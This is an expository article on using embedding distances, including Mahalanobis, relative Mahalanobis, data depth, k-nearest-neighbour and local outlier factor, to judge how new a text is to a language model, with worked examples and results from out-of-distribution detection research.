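# Embedding distance as a measure of how new a text is to a language model

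## What it means to measure a text's novelty with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The list has a fixed length, so it marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. Embedding models, the networks built for this job, put texts with similar meanings near one another. Search engines use this to match a query with a page that shares none of its words. Researchers who study language models also use it. They embed a new text and the text a model learned from, and take the distance between them as a measure of how new the text is to the model.

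Measuring the distance takes little computation and requires no labels. A hospital that runs a chatbot can compute a distance for every question and pass those with large distances to a person, since a doctor cannot check every reply. Developers who assemble training corpora use very small distances to find texts that repeat each other in different words.

### From a text to a vector

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the usual steps for computing an embedding. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, then computes a vector for each token using information from the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. Finally, pooling combines the token vectors into one. Most models average them, some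 use the vector of a special summary token instead, and a few take the largest value in each coordinate. The final vector has the same length whether the text is three words or three pages. For example, EmbeddingGemma, a small open model from Google that *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations* (2026) applies to medical abstracts, accepts up to 2,048 tokens and returns 768 numbers.

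Pooling alone does not make distance follow meaning. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested this on BERT, an early transformer with no training in comparing sentences. Using seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for relatedness from 0 to 5, they compared the ranking by vector similarity with the ranking by human ratings. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, averaged BERT vectors scored 54.8 and the summary token 29.2. Averages of GloVe vectors, an older technique with one vector per word regardless of context, scored 61.3. Reimers and Gurevych then trained BERT further on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. With the same averaging step, the score rose to 74.9.

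Another of their training objectives shows more plainly how such a space gets its shape. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor *a*, a positive text *p* that should lie near it, and a negative text *n* that should lie farther off. Writing *s* for a text's vector, training minimises

max(‖s_a − s_p‖ − ‖s_a − s_n‖ + ε, 0)

which reaches zero once the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative by at least the margin ε. Everything then depends on who picks the triplets. In one of their datasets the anchor and the positive came from the same section of a Wikipedia article and the negative from a different section. For the anchor "Arnold joined the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988", the positive was a sentence about media attention in 2012 and the negative was one about golf. "Close" in that space means "likely to share a section", which is a reasonable notion of similarity but hardly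 the only one. Baidya makes the general point with questions and answers: a model that learned from paraphrases may put a question far from its own correct answer, because the wording of the two has little in common.

### Hidden states of a language model

A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. Getting a single vector for a whole text requires choosing a layer and which tokens to use. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices of token, which are to take the hidden state of the last token, which can contain information from all the tokens before it, or to average the hidden states of many tokens.

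Unlike a sentence embedding model, a generative model is trained to predict the next token, and nothing in that objective trains its last hidden state to summarise the text. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) lists three ways to deal with this. One is to change the input, as PromptEOL does by wrapping the sentence in a prompt asking for its meaning in one word and taking the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Another is to continue training until the model becomes an embedding model, as was done with E5-Mistral and LLM2Vec. The third is to look for a better layer, since the middle layers often beat the final one across 32 embedding tasks.

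A clear advantage of hidden states is that they can come from the model being studied. A separate embedding model has its own training data and its own way of measuring similarity, so two texts it places close together may be far apart in the studied model. However, hidden states were not built for comparing meanings, as the embedding model's space was, so a researcher has to give up one advantage or the other.

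### Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and it ignores their lengths. Euclidean distance, ‖u − v‖, is the ordinary straight-line distance, and length does affect it: a vector and its triple have cosine similarity 1 but can lie far apart. Many systems therefore rescale every embedding to length 1. The two measures then carry the same information, because

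‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

For embeddings of unit length, a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a squared Euclidean distance of 0.10 and a distance of 0.316. At a cosine of 0.80, the squared distance is 0.40 and the distance is 0.632, so the drop from 0.95 to 0.80 doubles the distance. Both measures rank neighbours in the same order, and Reimers and Gurevych got roughly the same results with either.

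An embedding distance is informative only when compared with the distances that are normal among the known texts. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) notes that the sentence vectors of BERT and related models tend to crowd into a narrow cone, where even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.80 might therefore be normal for unrelated texts in such a space, even if it might indicate a paraphrase in another.

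### Distributions, detection and AUROC

Those known texts form the reference set, and the target model is the model whose behaviour someone wants to predict. A text is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the reference set and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The table applies these terms to a bank's automatic assistant that has learned to handle money transfers. Three of the table's sentences come from the examples of Liu and colleagues.

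| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | The model whose behaviour is to be predicted | The assistant that sorts customers' messages |
| Reference set | The texts from which one measures distance | Past requests such as "I would like to make a transfer." |
| In-distribution | From the same distribution as the reference set | "Please send 50 euros to my sister." |
| Near-OOD | A new category in the same domain | "What is in my bank accounts?" |
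| Far-OOD | Another domain | "Who was the first American in space?" |
| Failure detection | Picking out the inputs on which the target model errs, OOD or not | Flagging "Same again to my landlord", a transfer request that the assistant files as a complaint |

The terms "near" and "far" describe the size of a shift, while *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) sorts shifts by kind. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to a class the model has no label for, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. In a background shift, the labels still apply but the setting changes, as when a film-review classifier receives book reviews.

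The standard measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, interpret it as the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. If the score is distance, the positives are balance queries and the negatives are transfer requests, an AUROC of 0.9 means that a random balance query has a larger distance than a random transfer request nine times in ten.

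A distance score with an AUROC near 0.9 can still be a poor filter. Liu and colleagues treated half of the request types in a banking dataset as known and the other half as new, and scored each request by its distance in the hidden states of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. The AUROC was 0.896, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the known requests also accepted about 57% of the new ones.

OOD detection and failure detection are separate tasks, even when the same score is used for both. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews on IMDB, and it got 11.9% of the held-out IMDB reviews wrong even though they were in-distribution. Their score, which was the classifier's top probability rather than a distance, reached an AUROC of 0.82 at finding those errors and 0.95 at telling product reviews from IMDB reviews. A classifier can also do well on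 OOD text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports a classifier with 93.8% accuracy on the film-review sentences it was trained for and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. A detector that flagged every Yelp review and none of the film-review sentences would be perfect at OOD detection, but it would flag texts that the classifier handles as well as its own.

### Three senses of "new"

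Researchers have not settled on a term for this. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) finds that they use the names of the fields in its title interchangeably. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) distinguishes three terms. If cats are the normal case, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier because it is an improbable cat, and a new breed of cat is a novelty because the distribution has shifted. The review then drops the distinction, on the ground that the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same.

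For embeddings of text it is worth keeping three properties apart:

- A text may be far from every known text. Its distance to even the closest member of the reference set is large.
- A text may lie in a region of low density. If p is the probability density of the reference distribution, p(x) falls below some threshold.
- A text may come from a different source. Some process other than the one behind the reference set produced it.

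If the reference set is many thousands of IMDB film reviews, a book review on GoodReads that says "Beautifully told, and the best ending in years" comes from a new source. By the other two standards the sentence is familiar, because film reviewers often write almost the same thing and its vector would be close to many of theirs. Nothing computed from the vector could identify the source, because a film reviewer could have written the same words, which would have the same vector.

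A text can also be close to a known text in a region where texts are sparse, or far from every known text in a region where texts are dense. Suppose one IMDB user wrote a review in the form of a soup recipe, and a second user copies it with one word changed. The copy is very close to a known text, but its region holds only that one review out of many thousands. Or suppose the reference set is a sample of only a hundred reviews and happens to include no reviews of westerns. An ordinary review of a western then has no close neighbour in the sample, though such reviews are common on the site.

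High density does not mean that a text is typical of the source, as *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) points out. In a 768-dimensional bell curve with unit variance in every direction, the density peaks at the mean, yet nearly all samples lie about √768, or 28, from it. Similarly, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that repetition alone can considerably raise the probability a language model assigns to a passage, wherever the passage comes from. Density also depends on the coordinates. Stretching one region of the space lowers the density there, although the texts are the same. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that reversible transformations of this sort can impose an arbitrary ranking by density, even on a representation that holds only task-relevant information.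 Low density is therefore always relative to a particular embedding model.

The two main distance scores measure the first two properties. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text lies from the reference set as a whole, and it stands in for low density if the set is roughly bell-shaped. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far a text lies from the known texts most similar to it. But benchmarks usually grade both scores by whether they recover the source. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to this substitution in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. In their simplest demonstration, they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. The dogs landed among the cats because the training task had not required the features that tell the two apart, and Mahalanobis distance separated the new images from the old with an AUROC of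 0.537.

### The inference from distance to trouble

The hospital with the chatbot does not care about any of the three properties for its own sake. It wants to know which answers are likely to be wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection, and they trace it to a belief that what a network knows is equivalent to the information in its training set. Applied to embedding distance and language models, the reasoning needs three premises:

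1. Distance in the embedding space tracks difference in meaning.
2. The reference set represents what the target model learned from.
3. The target model handles worse what is new to it.

A patient's question to a chatbot about a rare drug interaction might be far from the reference set. Premise 1 fails if the distance reflects only the patient's dialect. Premise 2 fails if the reference set is a sample of web pages and the chatbot also trained on a pharmacology handbook that the sample doesn't include. Premise 3 fails if the question is unlike anything in the training data but the chatbot still works out the right answer from facts about each drug. The conclusion needs all three premises to hold, at least roughly and for the kind of text being measured.

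People also make the reverse inference, treating a small distance as a sign that the answer is safe. This further assumes that the target model does well on familiar text, but the IMDB classifier misjudged 11.9% of ordinary IMDB reviews.

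## Mahalanobis distance: how far a text lies from the reference set as a whole

Mahalanobis distance summarizes the reference set by the mean of its embeddings and a covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. It measures how far a new text's embedding is from that mean, giving more weight to differences in directions where the reference embeddings vary less.

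### The formula

Write z for the embedding of the new text and z₁, …, z_N for those of the reference texts. The mean μ is the average of the zᵢ, and the covariance matrix Σ is the average of (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ. The distance is

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Many papers leave out the square root and call d² the distance; d² ranks texts in the same order as d. If every coordinate had variance 1 and no two were correlated, d would be the Euclidean distance from the mean.

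Correlated coordinates change the picture. Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.9. In a bank's transfer requests, the first coordinate might rise when a customer names an amount and the second when the customer names a recipient, and most customers name both or neither. For a text at (a, b) the formula becomes

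d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the mean. For (1, 1), d² is 0.2/0.19 ≈ 1.05, so the Mahalanobis distance is about 1.03. For (1, −1), d² is 3.8/0.19 = 20, so the Mahalanobis distance is about 4.47. Neither coordinate of (1, −1) is unusual by itself, but the combination is rare among the known requests.

The same result follows from looking along the directions in which the cloud of points is longest and shortest. In the example, the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 0.1 along the diagonal through (1, −1). Both points have a squared length of 2, and 2/1.9 = 1.05 while 2/0.1 = 20. In general, if l_i is how far the text lies from the mean along the i-th such direction and λ_i is the variance there,

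d² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_D²/λ_D

where D is the length of the embedding. Each term averages 1 over the reference texts, so d² averages D. With 768 coordinates, a distance of about 28 is therefore ordinary. If the embeddings follow a bell curve, distances vary little around that figure, and fewer than one reference text in a thousand reaches 30.

Dividing by λ_i also makes the estimate fragile. A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless the reference set holds at least 769 texts. With somewhat more texts than that, the smallest variances are still poorly estimated, and an error in a tiny λ_i changes the distance a great deal. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) mention this problem in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* and add that the computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the embedding's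 length.

### Gaussian likelihood and class means

Mahalanobis distance has a direct link to probability. If the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, then the log-density at z is

log p(z) = −½ d²(z) − ½ log det Σ − (D/2) log 2π

Only the first term depends on the text, so a larger distance always means a lower density. In the two-coordinate example, the density at (1, 1) is about 13,000 times the density at (1, −1). Without the Gaussian assumption, a larger distance need not mean a lower density.

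A single Gaussian is a poor description of a reference set with distinct classes. The usual version for classifiers, which Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace to work by Kimin Lee and colleagues in 2018, gives each class c its own mean μ_c. All classes share one covariance matrix, which averages the spread of the texts around their own class means. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

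d²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The classes share a covariance matrix partly out of necessity. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) used CLINC150, a dataset of about 15,000 training requests to a digital assistant in 150 classes, or intents. That is about 100 requests per intent, far too few to estimate a separate 768-by-768 matrix for each. Sharing the matrix also keeps the log det Σ term the same for every class, so the nearest class is the one with the highest density, but it assumes that all classes spread out in the same way.

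### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Because d² adds up a term for every direction, the many directions unrelated to novelty can outweigh the few that are related to it. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* with simulated vectors of 1,024 numbers. Two known classes have means of −1 and +1 in the first coordinate and 0 in all the others, and every coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.25. New points differ from known ones only in the first coordinate, where their mean is −3 or +3.

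The first coordinate alone easily separates known points from new ones. In that coordinate, a new point lies about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance on average. But the remaining 1,023 coordinates add about 1,023 to the squared distance of every point, known or new, and this sum varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 45, which is often enough to hide the added 64. By this arithmetic, a random new point should have a larger distance than a random known point about 83% of the time, which agrees with the AUROC of 0.831 that Ren and colleagues measured.

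Their remedy is to fit a second, background Gaussian to all the reference data without regard to class, and to subtract the squared distance under it:

relative distance = min over c of d_c²(z) − d₀²(z)

In the 1,023 irrelevant coordinates, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly identical, so their terms cancel. In the first coordinate, the background is much wider because it covers both classes, so it cancels little of the 64. A new point then scores about 56 on average and a known point about 0, and the AUROC rises to 1. Apart from a constant and a factor of −2, the relative distance is a log-likelihood ratio that compares how well the text fits the best class with how well it fits the reference set as a whole.

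Ren and colleagues also tested the method on CLINC150, which includes requests that fit none of its 150 intents. With embeddings from BERT before fine-tuning, plain Mahalanobis distance detected these requests with an AUROC of 0.755, and relative distance raised that to 0.920. After they fine-tuned BERT to classify the intents, relative distance no longer helped, scoring 0.976 against 0.979 for plain distance. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that don't help tell the intents apart, which leaves little for the background Gaussian to cancel.

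The correction should therefore matter most for general-purpose embeddings, which carry much information irrelevant to any one task. It requires either a reference set divided into classes or a background Gaussian fitted to a different, broader body of text. Without either, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are the same, and the relative distance is zero for every text.

### The results of 2021 on intent detection

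Podolskiy and colleagues established Mahalanobis distance as the leading score for text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT but trained on more varied data, to classify known requests by intent. They then measured each test request's distance from the nearest intent in the fine-tuned model's embedding space.

They compared this with two alternatives. Softmax confidence is Hendrycks and Gimpel's top-probability score, and a low score marks a request as new. The likelihood ratio uses two language models, one trained on the known requests and the other on the same requests with random noise added. A request is suspect if the first model assigns it a probability hardly higher than the second does.

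Besides CLINC150, they used ROSTD and SNIPS. ROSTD contains requests in 12 classes, along with OOD utterances that are mostly subjective, vague or very emotional. SNIPS has seven intents and no OOD requests, so they repeatedly held out randomly chosen intents and treated those as new. The table gives the AUROC, then the share of new requests wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the known ones, both averaged over ten runs.

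| Dataset | Likelihood ratio | RoBERTa with softmax confidence | RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.914 (39.9%) | 0.971 (12.5%) | 0.984 (7.3%) |
| ROSTD | 0.977 (9.3%) | 0.993 (1.8%) | 0.998 (1.0%) |
| SNIPS | 0.835 (58.1%) | 0.953 (18.2%) | 0.976 (11.2%) |

Some of the wide gap between Mahalanobis distance and the likelihood ratio is due to RoBERTa, because the likelihood ratio ran on LSTMs, an older and weaker type of network. The fair comparison is between the two RoBERTa columns, where the gains in AUROC are at most 0.023. These gains are still useful, since the share of new requests that go undetected on CLINC150 falls by about two fifths. With a convolutional network on SNIPS, Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence, scoring 0.871 against 0.937.

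Podolskiy and colleagues attribute this success to how fine-tuning arranges the embeddings. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, the means of the 150 CLINC150 intents were nearly at right angles to one another and almost equal in length, and known requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the mean of their own intent. Known requests therefore lay along roughly 150 of the many available directions. New requests had components in the other directions, where known requests vary very little. Mahalanobis distance divides by that small variance, so these components add a lot to the distance. Euclidean distance doesn't divide by the variance, and it did far worse.

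Ren and colleagues saw quite a different pattern in an image classifier trained on the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset. The new images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance and looked the same as known images in the rest. These two cases suggest that nobody can say in advance which directions are informative, and so which ones to keep.

Even in the favourable setting of fine-tuned RoBERTa, the detector's errors were concentrated on requests close in meaning to a known intent. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message".

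These results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern classifiers with a fixed list of intents. The score depends on the mean of each intent class, so it can't be computed in the same way for a generative model that translates or converses, which has no such list.

### One bell curve for many kinds of text

If the reference texts aren't divided into classes, fitting a single Gaussian to all of them can give badly misleading distances. Suppose half of a reference set consists of recipes and half of contracts. Along one direction, the recipes cluster around −3 and the contracts around +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall mean is then 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 3.04. A typical recipe has a distance of about 0.99, but a text at 0, which resembles nothing in the set, has a distance of 0 and therefore appears the most familiar.

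In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) make this objection to Mahalanobis distance for text generators. They projected hidden states from translation models onto two dimensions and found several clusters, whereas the method assumes one. Such a plot is enough to refute the assumption, but it cannot show how much the failure worsens the method's results in practice.

In their detection tests, Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and covariance matrix reached an average AUROC of 0.92 when the input was in the wrong language, such as Catalan given to a model that translates from Spanish. It reached 0.78 when the language was right but the kind of text was unfamiliar, such as medical documents or parliamentary debates, and 0.84 when a chatbot received unfamiliar kinds of conversation. The best of their own scores, which use the probabilities that the model assigns to its output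 words, reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.86. Mahalanobis distance is therefore still somewhat useful when its assumption is false, though the gap is largest when a translation model receives an unfamiliar kind of text.

The natural fix would be to use a mixture of several Gaussians. According to Müller and Hein, who work on images, such mixtures have worked only in small settings and with changes to how the network is trained. Attempts to fit them to an existing network have so far failed on large image datasets.

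### Vector length

The vectors of a single class can also depart from a Gaussian distribution. Müller and Hein studied why Mahalanobis distance works well for some image classifiers and poorly for others of similar accuracy. If the vectors of a class were Gaussian in a space of about a thousand dimensions, their lengths would barely vary. In the SwinV2-B classifier, the lengths varied widely within and between classes. The classes also differed in how they spread out, contrary to the assumption that they share a covariance matrix.

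As a result, the score partly measured vector length. Images with longer vectors got larger distances, whether or not they were new. When Müller and Hein shortened the vectors of new images, the detector missed more of them. Blank or single-colour images tend to produce short vectors, which explains why a detector could accept them.

The proposed fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance matrix, and does the same to each new vector. Across 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average share of new images wrongly accepted as known fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, again with a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. The fix did not help three of the 44, including two that didn't need it because their vector lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian predicts.

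Müller and Hein tested only image classifiers, so their results do not establish that scaling vectors to length 1 helps with text. It would change nothing for many embedding models, because their vectors already have length 1. It might help with hidden states, whose lengths can vary. It would probably help little with the fine-tuned RoBERTa of Podolskiy and colleagues, since the lengths of its class means on CLINC150 differed by only about 1%.

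### Data depth

Colombo and colleagues instead drop the Gaussian and replace the distance with a data depth, a measure of how central a point is in a cloud. They pick a random direction, order the texts along it and find the share of reference texts on each side of the new text. They repeat this for many directions and average the smaller shares. The depth is near 0.5 for a text in the middle of the cloud and near 0 for one outside it. The method requires no matrix inversion and makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud.

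They tested it on classifiers for film reviews, questions and newsgroup posts, using three types of encoder and repeating the training with different random seeds and stopping points. Data depth on the average of all layers reached a mean AUROC of 0.970, against 0.938 for Mahalanobis distance on the last layer. On the last layer alone, data depth scored 0.926, below Mahalanobis distance, so the advantage came from combining depth with more layers.

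Data depth has the same problem with several clusters. If the recipes and contracts form two mirror-image clouds, a text halfway between them has half of the set on each side in every direction, so it gets the greatest possible depth. Data depth also did poorly when Darrin and colleagues gave translation models closely related languages, scoring 0.57, barely above chance, compared with 0.70 for Mahalanobis distance. Two of the three authors had helped to develop the depth score, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

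### Averaging layers and tokens

Mahalanobis distance can also be applied to different vectors. The usual choice for a fine-tuned classifier is the summary token of the last layer, which training has shaped only for the classification task. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, average all the token vectors in each layer and then average the layers. On four benchmarks with RoBERTa, this raised the mean AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.993.

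Colombo and colleagues found the opposite in tests with RoBERTa, where averaging the layers lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.917 to 0.828. They suggest that averaged layers fit a Gaussian poorly, but this does not easily explain why Chen and colleagues saw gains with classifiers trained on the same four datasets. Token averaging cannot fully explain the conflict either, since Chen and colleagues got a small gain from averaging the layers of the summary token alone. The covariance matrix may be part of the explanation. Colombo and colleagues define the distance using only the training texts that share the new text's predicted class, whereas Chen and colleagues follow Podolskiy and colleagues, who pool all classes. An estimate from fewer texts is less stable, though neither group tested whether this accounts for the conflict.

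Chen and colleagues also broke down their gain by the kind of shift and found that it came almost entirely from changes of background. For a classifier trained on SST-2, a set of short excerpts from film reviews, the AUROC for detecting full-length IMDB reviews rose from 0.699 with the summary token to 0.976 with averaged vectors. For new categories of news story, where the subject changes but the style doesn't, it rose only from 0.834 to 0.838.

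Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from its vector. The classifiers predicted sentence length with 49% accuracy from the summary token and 91% from the averaged vectors, the largest improvement among the ten properties tested. IMDB reviews are far longer than SST-2 excerpts, so length alone might explain much of the averaged vectors' improvement on that pair.

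## Nearest-neighbour distance: how far a text lies from the most similar known texts

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a new text to the k-th closest text in the reference set, where the researcher chooses k. It requires no mean, covariance matrix or assumption about the shape of the reference set. A text halfway between the recipes and the contracts has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, but its nearest-neighbour distance is large because no reference text is close to it.

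### The algorithm and its results on images

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, already describe this distance as a common outlier score. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied it to the vectors of deep image classifiers, in four steps:

1. Compute a vector for every reference item and divide it by its length.
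2. Do the same for the new item.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new vector to every reference vector, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and take the k-th. This is the kNN distance, r.
4. Choose a threshold that accepts 95% of known items, and flag the new item if r exceeds it.

Choosing the threshold requires no examples of new items. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, computed each reference item's kNN distance within the reference set and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those distances. Their detector flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of fresh radar images produced the same way as the reference images, close to the intended 1%. An item must not count as its own neighbour, or every distance at k = 1 would be zero.

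Sun and colleagues compared the score with Mahalanobis distance on the same networks. The known images came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, or from the much larger ImageNet. Some networks had ordinary training and others contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in the vector space. The table gives the share of new images wrongly accepted as known at the 95% threshold, then the AUROC, both averaged over several collections of new images.

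| Known images and training | Mahalanobis distance | kNN distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 37.9% (0.865) | 29.2% (0.946) |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 16.5% (0.972) | 11.1% (0.979) |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 87.4% (0.555) | 54.7% (0.844) |
| ImageNet, contrastive | 63.2% (0.801) | 38.5% (0.909) |

With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, kNN distance did better than Mahalanobis distance on average, but worse on three of the five collections. For example, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 9.2% of the photographs of house numbers, compared with 28.0% for kNN distance. Its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two collections, including photographs of places, where it wrongly accepted 83.5%, compared with 47.8% for kNN distance.

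When the vectors were not divided by their length, the contrastive ImageNet network accepted nearly all of the new images as known. Known images had longer vectors than new ones, so two known images could lie far apart merely because both vectors were long.

The method also must store every reference vector, whereas Mahalanobis distance stores only the means and one matrix. A million vectors of 768 numbers take up about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Search software can still search this many vectors quickly. On ImageNet, scoring an image took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 28 for Mahalanobis distance.

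### Distance as an estimate of density

A kNN distance can be read as an estimate of density. Draw a ball of radius r around the new text, just large enough to contain k of the N reference texts. In d dimensions its volume is V r^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the density p is roughly constant inside the ball, a random reference text falls in it with probability p V r^d. The observed share is k/N, and setting the two equal gives

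p ≈ k / (N V r^d)

The estimated density is therefore proportional to k / (N r^d). Sun and colleagues show that the exponent is d − 1 for vectors of length 1, because these vectors lie on the surface of a sphere. With k and N fixed, a larger distance always means a lower estimated density, even without a Gaussian assumption.

When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet reference images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the share of new images wrongly accepted barely changed, from 38.5% to 39.2%. The formula explains this result, because the ratio k/N stayed the same and r should therefore stay about the same. If k is fixed instead, r shrinks as the reference set grows, so distances to corpora of different sizes are not comparable.

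The ranking is more reliable than the density estimate. With d = 768, a 1% increase in r lowers the estimate by a factor of about 2,000, so a small error in the distance makes the estimate meaningless.

### Small and large k

With k = 1, the score depends on a single reference text. If one film review in the reference set takes the form of a soup recipe, any other soup recipe will seem familiar. A larger k prevents this, because one stray text is no longer enough to make a new text seem familiar. But it also widens the ball that contains the k nearest neighbours, and the density may vary a lot inside a wide ball.

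Sun and colleagues bound the error with one term for each problem. The term √(1/k) shrinks as k grows, and the term (k/N)^(1/(d−1)) grows with k. Their CIFAR-10 vectors had 512 numbers (d = 512), and they used k = 50 with N = 50,000 images, so the terms are 0.14 and 0.99. The second term would hardly fall even with a million times as many images. It would still be about 0.7 if the vectors varied in only about 20 directions. The theory guarantees a good estimate with unlimited data, but it does not explain why the method works with the amount of data available in practice.

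Researchers choose k by trial. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Rainey and colleagues compared k = 1, 10 and 100 and considered the differences insignificant, though for one network the share of flagged images taken from a steeper angle fell from 91% at k = 10 to 72% at k = 100.

### Two clusters on a line

The two distance scores can disagree, for example when the reference set is six points on a line at −6, −5, −4, 4, 5 and 6. The set's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is √(154/6) ≈ 5.07. The table gives the scores of two new points against this set.

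| New point | Mahalanobis distance | kNN distance, k = 1 | kNN distance, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 6.5 | 1.28 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

The point 0 is as familiar as possible by Mahalanobis distance, and 6.5 is somewhat less familiar. By nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1, 6.5 is more familiar than 0. The density formula, with V = 2 for points on a line, gives 1/48 at 0 and 1/6 at 6.5, which is eight times as high.

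Nearest-neighbour distance is the useful measure when the training data really does have a gap between the two groups of points. Suppose the model learned only from recipes, the points on the left, and contracts, the points on the right. Then a text at 0 resembles nothing the model learned from, while a text at 6.5 is only a slightly unusual contract.

Mahalanobis distance is more useful when the gap is an accident of sampling. Suppose the coordinate measures how formal a text is, and the six points are a small sample from a corpus that covers the whole range. A moderately formal text at 0 is then ordinary, while one at 6.5 is closer to the edge. Still, the latter's distance of 1.28 is not unusual, since a fifth of all texts would lie farther from the mean if the corpus followed a bell curve.

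In the last column, k is larger than the number of points in each cluster, which is three. The fourth neighbour of 6.5 therefore lies in the other cluster, 10.5 away, and 0 again looks more familiar than 6.5. The same thing can happen with rare topics. If a corpus contains only three texts about beekeeping, a fourth will look new at k = 10, however closely it resembles them.

### Local outlier factor

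A single distance threshold works poorly if the embeddings of some kinds of text are packed more tightly than others. Rental contracts repeat the same clauses almost word for word, so their embeddings may lie close together, while those of poems may lie far apart. A threshold loose enough to accept ordinary poems as familiar will also accept a text that lies near the contracts but is quite unlike any of them.

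Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, proposed the local outlier factor for data of this kind. It compares the density around a text with the density around its neighbours. For a text x and a neighbour y, the calculation is

reach(x, y) = max(‖x − y‖, kNN distance of y)

density(x) = 1 / (average reach from x to its k nearest neighbours)

LOF(x) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(x)

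The maximum in the first line stops very small distances from producing extremely high densities. An LOF near 1 means x lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a large LOF means x is much more isolated than they are.

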